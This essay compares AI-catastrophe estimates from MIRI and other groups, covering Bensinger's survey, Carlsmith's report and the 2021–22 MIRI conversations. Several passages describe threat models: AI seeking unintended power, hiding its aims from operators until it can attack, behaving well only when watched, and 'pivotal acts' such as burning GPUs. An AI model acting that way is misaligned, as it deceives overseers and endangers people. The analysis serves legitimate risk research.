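# Why MIRI's estimates of AI catastrophe are higher than those of other AI safety groups

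## The groups and their estimates in 2021

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could go wrong and what might prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran the institute in 2021, think AI is far more likely than not to end in disaster for humanity. Most other people who study the danger professionally give lower estimates, which in 2021 mostly fell between 10% and 50%.

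Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has funded a good deal of AI safety research, including some of MIRI's, and its staff also write long reports. Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, builds the Claude models and does safety research on them. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and the university closed it in 2024.

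The AI systems these groups worried about did not exist in 2021. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that humans can. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than humans at almost every intellectual task. Takeoff is the transition from AGI to superintelligence, which may be gradual or abrupt. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, or at least not to pursue goals that are disastrous for people.

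### What a figure is an estimate of

Two percentages quoted in this debate may refer to different events. Extinction means that everyone dies. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, whether or not people die. Most of these researchers would call a permanent takeover an existential catastrophe even if the AI systems kept people alive in comfort. An existential catastrophe could also happen without an AI takeover, for example if a dictator ruled forever with the help of perfectly obedient AI.

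Estimates also depend on the period they cover. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% with no time limit and 5% for the next 50 years. A reader who saw only one of these figures in a headline couldn't tell which period it covered.

Then there is the matter of what the estimate takes for granted. A conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe given that something else happens first, such as the arrival of AGI. Leaving aside catastrophes that need no AGI, the two kinds of estimate fit together like this:

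P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe | AGI)

Suppose one researcher thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2070 and a 90% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. Another puts these chances at 90% and 20%. Both will report an 18% risk by 2070, though they disagree about how soon AGI will come and how dangerous it is.

### Bensinger's survey

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the groups. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran the survey to check an old prediction he had repeated in a forum argument. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put more than 10% on a permanent, drastic loss from unsolved technical problems. In May 2021 he sent the survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The recipients were MIRI's research team,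 people who had recently left OpenAI, and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, whom he reached through a contact at each organization.

The two questions both asked for the probability that the future as a whole would be "drastically less" valuable than it might have been. In the first, the cause was humanity's failure to do enough technical AI safety research. A note explained that the comparison was with a world otherwise like this one in which ten thousand well-coordinated researchers work on the problem for 200 years before AGI arrives. In the second, the cause was AI systems failing to do, or to optimize for, "what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Neither question set a date or asked respondents to assume that anyone builds AGI.

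The mean across all replies was about 0.3 on the first question and 0.4 on the second, and the medians were 0.2 and 0.3. The anonymized answers can be grouped by the employer each person declared.

| Declared affiliation | Replies | First question, mean | Second question, mean | Second question, median | Second question, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.66–0.98 |
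| OpenAI | 6 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.02–0.30 |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.06–0.50 |
| FHI | 10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.10–0.56 |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.15–0.63 |
| None declared | 16 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.03–0.95 |

Another respondent, who declared no employer, gave ranges instead of numbers. The 22 people who declared an employer other than MIRI had a mean answer of 0.28 and a median of 0.26 on the second question.

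The samples are tiny. The two Berkeley answers were 0.15 and 0.63, so their average is close to neither. But the lowest MIRI answer to the second question, 0.66, was higher than every answer from people who declared another employer. If employer had nothing to do with opinion, five people picked at random from those 27 would be the five most pessimistic only about once in 80,000 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation of the gap. Differences in who chose to reply explain it better, since 17 MIRI people received the survey and only five replies named MIRI as the employer. The other twelve may not have replied, or may have left the employer field blank.

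No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation, and Bensinger did not survey Anthropic, which was only months old. Some of the people who had recently left OpenAI may have been working there, but none of them can be identified from the replies, so the survey has no figure for Anthropic.

The comments suggest that respondents were not all estimating the same thing. One Open Philanthropy respondent who answered 0.5 to the second question was counting worlds in which human preferences are so incoherent that no AI could ever have satisfied them. An FHI respondent who also answered 0.5 was counting worlds where advanced AI never arrives and the best futures are never reached, and thought the answer would be about 15% on a narrower reading. Broad readings like these make the non-MIRI figures too high as estimates of the risk from AI that acts against people. One MIRI respondent who answered 0.96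 similarly said the figure might drop to 0.85 if the question excluded developers who did not care what their system did. On a strict reading, the gap between MIRI and everyone else was therefore probably no smaller than it appears in the table, and it may have been larger.

The survey also showed that even people who followed the field closely had a poor idea of what its members thought. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the researchers from five organizations would give more than 10% on the first question, but only 11 of the 19 who declared one of those affiliations did (58%). Before publishing the results, he invited guesses, and one reader commenting on his *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021) expected a mean of 40% from MIRI on that question and 7% from everyone else. The actual means were 70% and about 19%.

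### Why an earlier survey came out lower

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had surveyed a similar group nine months earlier. They wrote to 135 researchers and 75 replied. The mean probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 0.23 and the median was 0.1, compared with a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0.3 on Bensinger's second question. Their definition was broader because it included deliberate misuse of AI and wars that AI makes worse. A broader event cannot be less likely than a narrower one inside it, so on wording alone their figures should have been higher than Bensinger's.

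The larger share of MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey explains little of why its estimates were higher. Five of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey. Without those five, the mean on the second question falls from 0.40 to 0.35, and the median stays at 0.3. Some respondents who left their employer blank may also have worked at MIRI, but the 22 who named another employer still had a median of 0.26, more than twice the earlier survey's.

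Bensinger wondered whether his name affected the answers. Respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, and some had followed the forum argument in which he had said so. They may have anchored on his view or wanted to please him. This seems plausible, but the data don't show whether it happened.

The surveys also collected answers differently. Bensinger left a blank for a number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list that began at 0.0001%, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger thought respondents would take such a list as a hint about which answers are normal, though he doubted that putting the low options first made much difference. Clarke and colleagues' earlier survey also left out OpenAI and DeepMind and included several groups for which AGI was a side interest. With so many differences, nobody can say how much each contributed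 to the gap between the two medians, which are best taken as rough bounds on what safety researchers outside MIRI thought.

Social pressure is another possible explanation. Bensinger argued that calling a danger likely makes a person sound like a crank, while calling it unlikely but worth attention makes them sound like a sober scientist. Some researchers also feared that loud warnings would start a panic or a race to build AGI first. One commenter on the survey admitted to having twice given lower odds of transformative AI than usual to people who might find the real number off-putting, and only noticing afterwards. This is decent evidence that public estimates run low, but it does little to explain the difference between the surveys, because the earlier one also promised anonymity and still produced lower estimates. Critics have also suspected pressure in the other direction. In Scientific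 American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers worried that a later and much larger poll leaned towards alarm.

The most obvious reason people at one organization agree with each other is that they chose to work there. Someone who puts the risk at 2% has little reason to join MIRI, and someone who puts it at 98% would probably not want to work at a company that builds the technology. After joining, people talk mostly to their colleagues. The five MIRI answers, which average 0.8, are therefore far from independent readings of the evidence, as are the six from OpenAI, which average 0.21. Joe Carlsmith makes this point about himself in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy. He writes that the people he talks to most about the subject are "heavily selected for being concerned", and he expects this to bias his judgment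 in ways that are hard to correct.

### Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%

That report is the best place to see a gap between two estimates come apart into its pieces, because Carlsmith showed his arithmetic and Soares redid it with his own numbers. (The figures are personal. Carlsmith said when he posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that it did not give Open Philanthropy's institutional view.)

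Carlsmith estimates the probability of one kind of disaster by 2070, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He splits this scenario into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Nate Soares's figures come from his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), where he chose them off the cuff to the nearest 5%.

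| Premise, each given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
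| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | about 5% | about 69% |

Soares's overall estimate is about thirteen times Carlsmith's. The third and fifth premises, on how hard alignment is and whether a disaster would spread until people permanently lost control, together account for a factor of more than five. The first premise, on the date of AGI, accounts for a factor of only 1.3, so the gap remains large if that premise is true. Carlsmith's remaining numbers then give about 8% and Soares's about 81%.

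Soares thinks alignment is too hard to solve in the time between the first team building a capable enough AGI and someone else deploying one, though he does not claim it is harder than anything people have ever solved. He compares hoping that it will turn out easy to hoping that one's code will have no bugs. Carlsmith instead expects researchers to have years to work, with help from AI tools, on systems advanced enough for them to learn something about the real problem. He also gives some weight to the possibility that AI systems will simply do what people train them to do.

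Their disagreement over the fifth premise was about warning shots, meaning failures bad enough to frighten everyone but small enough to survive. Soares thought they would be rare. He thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would be very nearly able to kill everybody, and that progress might carry systems past the narrow range in between. He also expected governments to waste any warning they got, citing the coronavirus pandemic, which did not stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he pointed out that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters, set off a strong public reaction. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could readily imagine research bans, and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centers. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but he did not expect one of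 that size.

Soares also objects to the method, because people who want to look reasonable avoid extreme numbers and put each premise near 50%. Whatever the subject, that habit yields about 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three. He noted that 5% falls between the two. This error is called the multiple-stage fallacy, and part of it comes from treating premises as more independent than they are. Two unrelated premises that are each 50% likely will both hold 25% of the time, but if one hidden fact settles both, they will hold together 50% of the time. People who multiply probabilities have to raise the later ones to allow for this, and Soares doubts that they raise them enough. He found the same problem in his own estimates. He had given 85%, 95% and 95% on a three-premise version of the argument, for a total of 77%, but got only 69% when he split it into six premises. He thought even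 77% was too low.

Soares's remedy is to treat survival as requiring several conditions too. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, and someone gives these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares used these numbers not as his own estimates but to show that whichever outcome requires several conditions looks unlikely.

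Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and tried the three-premise version himself. His estimate was again about 5%, but under Soares's rule of thumb, it should have been higher. This counts somewhat against the objection, but Carlsmith admits that he was by then used to thinking in six steps, which weakens the evidence. His main reply is that some predictions really do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities of the parts. In the forum thread under the draft report, he added that refusing to split a claim up can hide how much it requires. He also replied that the survival argument works only if humanity needs all three things, and there is surely some chance of surviving with two.

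Carlsmith has the stronger argument on one point. His first three premises already multiply to 21%, so changing the later ones could not raise his estimate to 69%. He would have to change his mind about how hard alignment is, how strong the incentives are, or when the systems arrive. Soares could answer that Carlsmith's 40% for the alignment premise itself comes from wanting to look moderate. He may be right, but they would then be disagreeing about alignment rather than about multiplying probabilities. However, Carlsmith himself says his overall estimate is unstable. It varies between 1% and 10% with his mood, and low and high values for the premises give results from about 1% to about 40%.

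Twelve reviewers of the report, including Soares, gave estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who did not work at MIRI, put it at 65%. The median was around 3%, slightly below Carlsmith's own estimate, and Soares's estimate was among the highest.

Soares's comments appeared in late 2021, shortly before MIRI began releasing the chat logs that Bensinger collected as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He did not change the six published values, but he had told Soares he was thinking of revising the fifth, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage might be closer to losing control altogether than he had assumed.

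## The 2021–22 conversations on takeoff and the difficulty of alignment

The conversations took place between September and November 2021, mostly in Discord chat rooms that MIRI set up, and MIRI published them from November 2021 to March 2022. Yudkowsky made most of the pessimists' case, with help from Soares. Those who disagreed with him included Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI and started the Alignment Research Center. MIRI describes the transcripts as deliberately raw. The editors fixed typos, reworded a few confusing sentences and moved some messages, but removed nothing of substance except the names of people who did not want to appear.

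Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one argument as his main one. He said that he chooses what to argue according to what the other person doubts, which varies from person to person. The logs are therefore good evidence of which steps in his case other researchers rejected, but not of how much weight he puts on each.

### Can an AI do hard science without being dangerous?

Ngo agreed that people would find it very difficult to align arbitrarily capable AI. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he expected AI systems to be doing most of the alignment work by the time it was needed. If they become excellent alignment researchers before they become able and inclined to seize power, humans may never face the hardest version of the problem alone. Ngo and Yudkowsky spent their first two sessions on whether AI systems could become that good at alignment research without also becoming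 able to seize power.

Yudkowsky called the dangerous property consequentialism. He meant choosing actions by working out which ones bring about a given outcome, not the moral theory that judges acts by their results. For example, a person who gets food in one environment will also get food in a very different one, using different movements. Something inside the person must be selecting movements that lead to food, whether or not the person thinks of it that way.

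His argument starts from the complexity of the world. An AI that followed rules instead of searching for a route to its goal would need an unmanageable number of rules, one for every situation it might meet. Training an AI to succeed at hard problems will therefore tend to produce general machinery for finding routes to goals. Yudkowsky then argued that this machinery carries over to tasks nobody trained it for. You cannot build a system that is very good at driving red cars but nowhere near able to drive blue ones. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but they can also do mathematics. Finally, he argued that a system good at getting around obstacles to a scientific result will also be good at getting around people who interfere with it. Soares compared such a system to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and corrects for mirrors, and would correct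 for humans trying to redirect it in the same way.

Yudkowsky did not think this applied equally to all intellectual work. He thought an AI might prove hard theorems by combining many shallow patterns with a lot of search. If one computer-checkable proof could save the world, he said, finding it would immediately become the obvious research direction. He considered science more dangerous because it requires forming hypotheses about the real world and planning experiments, and because people have to understand and judge the results. He could not think of a way to use the safer kinds of AI to stop other people from building the dangerous kind.

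Ngo replied that humans seek power for reasons that AI training need not reproduce. Our ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings and compete with each other. Their genes also could not pass on what they had learned, so each child had to learn it again, which favored very general learners. Yudkowsky accepted these points about evolution. Ngo argued that a network trained on scientific questions gets much less of a push towards power, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already do many reasoning tasks without pursuing much of anything. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days, which would be superb at finding patterns in the data but would forget what it was doing if it ran for a month. He thought an AI could have a little ability to plan for effects in the world without having a lot.

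Yudkowsky thought the important question was whether the machinery was there at all. He said that asking the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking for a hundred million. He also recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000, which suggested that limits set in training might not hold. Ngo did not find a tenfold increase surprising. Each also thought that ignorance would bias people toward the other's view. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two tasks have in common will overestimate how easily the tasks can be separated, while Ngo said that people who don't know how different abilities work will lump them together. Both biases are plausible, and nobody can tell which way to correct without knowing how large each one is.

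When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked again on September 14, Ngo asked how much to trust an abstraction like consequentialism. Yudkowsky's early work had heavily emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design until it far exceeds human ability. Deep learning then produced powerful systems without it, largely because companies used far more computing power. Ngo worried that consequentialism might similarly be real but matter less than expected in the years when people have to act.

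Yudkowsky answered that he had been right about recursive self-improvement but that something else had happened first. His claim, which he still believed, was that recursive self-improvement would carry an AGI far beyond human level, not that it would get AI to human level. He admitted that he had missed a more boring route to rapid progress and said he could be wrong about other things in similar ways. Ngo pointed out that the argument for extinction then needs the extra premise that nothing else will make consequentialism much less relevant. Yudkowsky granted this and thought another surprising revolution before AGI was quite possible, but he compared expecting one to help in the right place to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched. Ngo asked how likely it was that what Yudkowsky called a miracle would save humanity. Yudkowsky said less than 10%, largely because people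 were so unprepared to use one.

Ngo's point is a good reason not to be nearly certain of Yudkowsky's conclusion. It is a weaker reason to think the risk is low, because Ngo described a brilliant scientist with little ability to plan but could not show that training would produce one. Yudkowsky said that seeing why consequentialism is everywhere takes homework exercises that he did not know how to set, and an outsider cannot give much credit to a reason he could not convey. When they moved on to politics, Ngo was "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree" about AI cognition. Yudkowsky thought his model ruled out something that Ngo's allowed. Ngo said this was partly right, but that he had in mind a broad range of ways Yudkowsky might be wrong.

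### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

The same evening, Yudkowsky and Christiano began to argue about *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay Christiano had published in 2018. *Takeoff Speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In 2021, world output was growing by 3% or 4% a year, which would double it in about 20 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

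Christiano argued that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have one that is slightly worse. The slightly worse one will be nearly as useful, so people will deploy it and make money from it. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train a weaker one that would still transform it. He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. At some point AI will make AI research twice as fast, and the next doublings might take six months and then three. AI would overtake human researchers at about the time the two were equally fast, so it would not go straight from useless to unstoppable.

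He also suggested measuring how long an AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence without human help, and guessed that this time might halve every year. At that rate, an AI that needed two years would arrive about 13 years before one that needed two hours, so it would reach superintelligence long before the faster one was built.

A gradual takeoff should lower the risk, partly for the reasons Carlsmith gave, since it would leave time to practice on systems close to the dangerous ones and to react to early failures. It would also make it harder for any single project to get far ahead of its rivals. But Christiano thought the danger came mainly from AI creating new competitors with different goals, rather than from speed. A week later, in the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he called the threat "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", though he thought a fast takeoff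 made advance preparation more useful. Yudkowsky expected everyone to die even if Christiano was right about the economy. The argument over takeoff therefore explains less of the gap between their estimates than its length suggests.

### Chimpanzees, Go and other jumps

Yudkowsky objected that an earlier design with 95% of the technology often has far less than 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of what is in a human brain, but they have not got 10% of the way to the Moon. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so he concluded that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must be able to produce something vastly more general. He also gave the example of a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron sets off 0.999 others on average but keeps growing if each sets off 1.001.

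He doubted that the economy would show much warning either. He expected regulations to keep AI from building houses or selling vaccines however clever it became, so growth would stay at around 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. An AI's behavior could also change suddenly even if its abilities grew gradually, because an AI that could hide only 95% of what its actions meant from its operators would have good reason to wait until it could hide all of it before attacking.

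Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, but AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so they will find and exploit intermediate levels of generality on the way. He also thought that humans differ from chimpanzees mostly in brain size, and that the other changes were of a kind primates were already undergoing. Yudkowsky answered that if size were enough, elephants or large dinosaurs would have become intelligent first, since a bigger brain would have been relatively less of a burden for them. Cotra pointed out that this shows only that brain design improved at some point between dinosaurs and humans, not that there was a breakthrough after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky conceded that his model did not require such a breakthrough in the same way, though he still expected that many changes to brain circuitry had happened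 in that period. Human evolution is therefore weaker evidence for a sudden jump than he first suggested, and it is only one case.

The other main example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Christiano compared it with the trend since 1980, over which Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year. An early version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years before, and one of those stones came from extra computing power, so it was roughly on trend.

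Christiano first estimated that its successors were about five years ahead of the trend, then worked through the ratings again and settled on ten, which he agreed was a lot more. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the measure in hindsight to make progress look smooth, but Christiano said the graph dated from 2014. For chess, Christiano pointed to yearly ratings of the best programs and said he did not yet know how much neural networks had added.

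Christiano's view allowed for a ten-year jump in Go because few people had worked on it before DeepMind put a large team on the problem. He expected such jumps to become rare in fields where companies were already spending heavily, and he thought total spending on AI would reach trillions of dollars before transformative AI arrived. Yudkowsky replied that people in a crowded field can still neglect an important part of it. Plenty of people were investing in better software before AlphaGo, but no other team of that size was building anything like it. This is a fair objection to the claim that a jump cannot happen, but it gives little reason to expect one in the most valuable technology in the world.

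### Why they could hardly find anything to bet on

Yudkowsky kept saying that events had surprised people like Christiano. This annoyed Christiano, who offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, the size of industries, wages and robotics. But Yudkowsky's distinctive predictions were about the very end, when nobody could collect on a bet. For the years before that, he mostly expected what a good forecaster would expect from the trends, and said, "I don't think I know numbers." He wanted to bet that some trends in a large group would turn sharply upwards, without having to say which, but they never agreed on terms. Christiano answered that if their methods gave the same predictions until the end, neither had a better track record.

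Yudkowsky and Christiano found some signs that would favor one side. Yudkowsky said that $10 trillion of spending on AGI would fit Christiano's view perhaps 20 times better than his own. Christiano said that AI that looked very smart but added little economic value would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Later, in the comments under his 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano suggested a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 in which automation drove economic growth above 10%. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet on this before 2045 unless the world was ending.

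### The Olympiad bet

The post was mainly about the one clear disagreement they had found, which was over how likely an AI was to be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high school students with six problems over two days. The AI had to be built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest and be able to win gold on that year's problems, under the time limits of an existing challenge for AI systems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the probability at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, which he later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem (usually the sixth, under his rules) in one of those years.

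They staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, which Yudkowsky had given twice the probability Christiano had, the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's judgment would double, a gain of one bit. If no AI won gold, the odds would shift toward Christiano by the ratio of 92% to 84%, a gain of only about an eighth of a bit.

In a comment on the Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano later explained when he would concede. The AI could write ordinary or formal proofs, but had 4.5 hours for each day's problems and could submit only one final proof per problem. He would give no partial credit, and the developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

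In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal results at the Olympiad. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its own model without entering. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI said its model had worked within the contestants' time limits and used no tools or internet. Both systems solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth. A commenter under Christiano's post reported that the Manifold question had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming it, which meant Yudkowsky had won his bit.

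The result is weak evidence about catastrophe. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, and someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky at most twice as much as Christiano on questions of this kind. Christiano had written in advance that the bet mainly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so a jump there would not count against his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields. Even so, he had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which is a large change to base on one contest.

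The medals were weak evidence even about mathematics, as Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because the systems had one attempt at each problem and made no logical errors on those five.

### Shah and the generalization of alignment

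The final log, between Shah and Yudkowsky in November 2021, is about why alignment might generalize less well than capability, meaning that it would carry over less well from training to new situations. If so, an AI could behave well throughout training and then, in a new situation, remain just as competent but pursue something its developers never wanted.

Yudkowsky had given much of the reasoning in his talks with Ngo. He thought that the pattern behind effective action was simple and that simple patterns carry over to very different circumstances. He did not expect goals to carry over in the same way. Ngo had suggested that rewarding an AI on a large scale for following instructions could make its obedience about as strong as people's survival instinct. Yudkowsky replied that optimizing hard for one thing produces a liking for whatever accompanied it in training, and he cited human evolution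 as a precedent.

Shah was much more hopeful. In a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, he had estimated about a 90% chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention, largely because he expected gradual progress and thought researchers would correct problems as they came up. On that view, alignment has to carry over only to the next, somewhat more capable system, which people can then test and correct, rather than all the way to superintelligence in one step.

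Yudkowsky objects to this kind of hope in his comments on *Takeoff Speeds*. An AI that partly understands its situation will avoid some of the behavior its operators would notice and dislike, and the operators will take this as good news. Their tests would then measure how well the AI had learned what they look for. The objection is serious if AI systems learn to hide their aims before they do something clumsy enough to reveal them. If clumsy failures come first, developers get the practice Shah was counting on.

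### What the participants thought they had settled

Christiano said that the first debate mainly changed his understanding of Yudkowsky's view on AI profits. He had thought Yudkowsky expected some company to come out of nowhere with a hugely profitable model. He now understood that Yudkowsky expected this only of a model that could end the world, because regulation and general sluggishness would limit the profits from less capable models.

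Cotra then described a remaining disagreement on takeoff that Christiano accepted was probably the main one. It concerned how long the first AI systems able to reach superintelligence by improving themselves would take to do so. Yudkowsky thought they would need very little time. Christiano thought they would need a great deal, and that later systems would need steadily less as the technology improved.

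Yudkowsky suspected that he and Christiano had a deeper difference in how they thought, and was not sure they could resolve it. He thought that people who fit smooth trend lines to past events forget how surprising those events were at the time. Christiano thought trend lines had a far better record than other ways of forecasting.

Soares, who moderated the talks with Ngo, described the remaining disagreement in that dispute as being over whether there would be a fairly long period in which AI was not yet dangerous but was similar enough to dangerous AI for people to learn how to align it. Ngo and Christiano thought there probably would be. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that he expected less than five years between AI of roughly human ability and AI that could destroy the world.

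## "Death with Dignity", "A List of Lethalities" and Christiano's reply in 2022

On April 1, 2022, the month after the last of the conversations came out, Yudkowsky posted what looked like an announcement of a new MIRI strategy called "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, and that doubling its chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people stop aiming at survival and try to make the failure a little less disgraceful. For example, he thought it would be more dignified to die after someone had warned an AI company's managers that their system was plotting against them, even if the managers then went ahead.

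The date left readers unsure how serious Yudkowsky was. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Bensinger replied that, as far as he knew, the only jokes were the title and the answer to one question, in which Yudkowsky half pretended that the rest was a joke. The zeros were a figure of speech, but the pessimism was real. Bensinger denied that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below 5%, and pointed to the spread of MIRI answers in his own survey. Soares was already pessimistic in 2014, when the Financial Times reported that he saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose above 10% for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, then fell again when the politics got worse and he decided that some important people there understood less than he had thought.

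### Measuring progress in log odds

Yudkowsky gave "dignity" an exact unit. If p is the probability that humanity survives, the measure is

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Moving the odds of survival from 1:1000 to 2:1000 gains one bit and raises the probability from about 0.1% to 0.2%. Moving them from 1:1 to 2:1 also gains one bit, but raises the probability from 50% to 67%, which is about 167 times as many percentage points. Yudkowsky knew this, and said he had worked hardest when he thought the chance was near 50%. The advantage of log odds for a pessimist is that small contributions still count and can be added up. Ten doublings would turn 1:1000 into 1024:1000, or slightly better than even. He agreed that enough bits would mean survival, but did not expect people to find that many.

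He also warned against planning around convenient assumptions. Someone who says "we're doomed unless this works, so I'll assume it works" tends to make another such assumption at the next obstacle. After five assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the plan fits a world that is only about 0.03% likely. Christiano later agreed with this warning, and with using log odds. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish objected to the slogan, which he found demotivating. An "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand.

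### The list of lethalities as one argument

In June Yudkowsky published his reasons as a list of 43 points, which he called poorly organized. He set a low standard for success, saying he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not think alignment was impossible, and wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without such a textbook, he did not expect people to find the right methods in time and apply them correctly on the first attempt. Most of his points belong to a single argument, in which he tries to rule out the ways humanity might avoid catastrophe.

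Yudkowsky thought that deciding not to build AGI would only delay the catastrophe, because GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, are everywhere and people keep publishing better algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. The leader would therefore have to use its AI to stop everyone else, which he called a pivotal act. MIRI's present web version of the list mostly calls it a "pivotal use". His example was burning all GPUs, which he did not recommend but thought showed roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. He also thought there were no weak pivotal acts, meaning ones that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. Stopping every other developer takes a lot of power, and if people need an AI to work out how to do it, the AI must be able to do things they cannot.

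An AI that strong could also kill everyone. Yudkowsky called the first time someone runs one the "first critical try." People can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but a bad enough mistake with this one would leave nobody to learn from it. He said that practically all of the real danger came from having to get that first try right.

Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot train an AI directly on the dangerous case. They train it by scoring its behavior and adjusting it, and they cannot give it a low score after it has killed them. Its good behavior therefore has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones. Some problems may appear only in dangerous conditions, such as when the AI really could overpower its creators. An AI may also behave well only because people are watching, as he had argued before.

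As in the conversations, Yudkowsky expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations but not its goals. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that fits every training example and differs from the intended one elsewhere. His evidence was natural selection, which shaped humans entirely around passing on their genes. Humans became intelligent enough to reach the Moon but did not adopt passing on their genes as their goal, as their invention of contraception shows. He added that this divergence appeared long after humans had become generally intelligent, so a long period of good behavior from an AI would prove little.

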